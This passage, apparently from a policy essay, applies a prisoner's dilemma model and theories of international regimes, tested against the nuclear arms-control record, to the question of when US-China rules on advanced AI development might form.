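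The earlier prisoner's dilemma illustrates the effect. Suppose that a race by either country brings a chance p of a disaster worth −20 to both. If its rival holds back, a state gets 3 by also holding back and 5(1 − p) − 20p by racing, so holding back is better if p is above 8%. But if the rival is already racing, the state faces the same danger either way and gains a little by joining in. Fear of disaster therefore turns the dilemma into something like Rousseau's stag hunt, where each side will hold back only if it trusts the other to do so.

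In this example, a government that puts the danger at 2% will race, while one that puts it at 20% would prefer a deal. Evidence that brought their estimates closer could therefore help secure an agreement as much as better inspections would. They would still need verification to trust each other. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) maintain that governments can constrain the development of advanced AI in ways that others can verify and independent auditors can check. In another Just Security article, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) treat company leaders' warnings as reason enough for urgent legal work, without waiting for experts to agree.

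### When would AI rules form?

The main theories of regimes give different answers, and the nuclear record counts to some extent against each of them.

| Cause of rules | When they would form | Likely first rules | Problem in the nuclear record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dominant state | While the United States has a clear lead and wants rules | Conditions on access to American chips and models | No agreement in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb |
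| Shared interest | Once neither power expects a lasting lead and each can check the other | Notice of large training runs, and limits on third parties | American leaders had no settled view of their interests until the mid-1960s |
| Learning after a shock | Soon after an accident or attack changes leaders' beliefs | Rules against that kind of incident | Hiroshima produced bold proposals but no regime |

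Some American writers favour the first route. China Books Review's *Before parity* argues that the United States has only a short time to shape norms before China catches up, and recommends conditional cooperation. Salib wants Washington to threaten to restrict trade to bring China to a mutual deal. If hegemonic stability theory is right, this is the best time to act, and any rules can be expected to weaken as the American lead shrinks. Soviet opposition to the Baruch Plan suggests that China would refuse terms that looked designed to preserve that lead. American pressure worked much better on South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on the United States, than on the Soviet Union.

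A theory based on shared interest predicts almost the opposite, that the prospects will improve as the two countries become more evenly matched. Hatz reports a version of this argument by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND. They think the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading, and they doubt that a broad AI agreement will come before the major powers share an idea of stability. Daley's analysis is consistent with this, since a government that can't be sure of staying ahead has more use for a warning about its rival. But closely matched rivals may also race harder, because a small effort could put either one ahead.

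According to the knowledge school, the timing depends on events. The hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis, and the exporters' meetings followed India's nuclear test. The AI incidents of 2026 may already have had a small effect, since Washington and Beijing agreed to set up an incident channel. A larger shock might lead to stricter rules, or it might convince each government that it needs to be first. Whether leaders came to fear the technology or their rival would depend on who seemed to be at fault.

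If rules do form, how they form could help to distinguish these explanations. If China accepted largely American terms after being pressured, that would support the theory of a dominant state. Shared interest would be the better explanation if the two governments agreed as their abilities converged and monitoring improved, without a major accident. To establish learning, historians would again need private records showing that leaders changed their minds, in this case after an AI incident.
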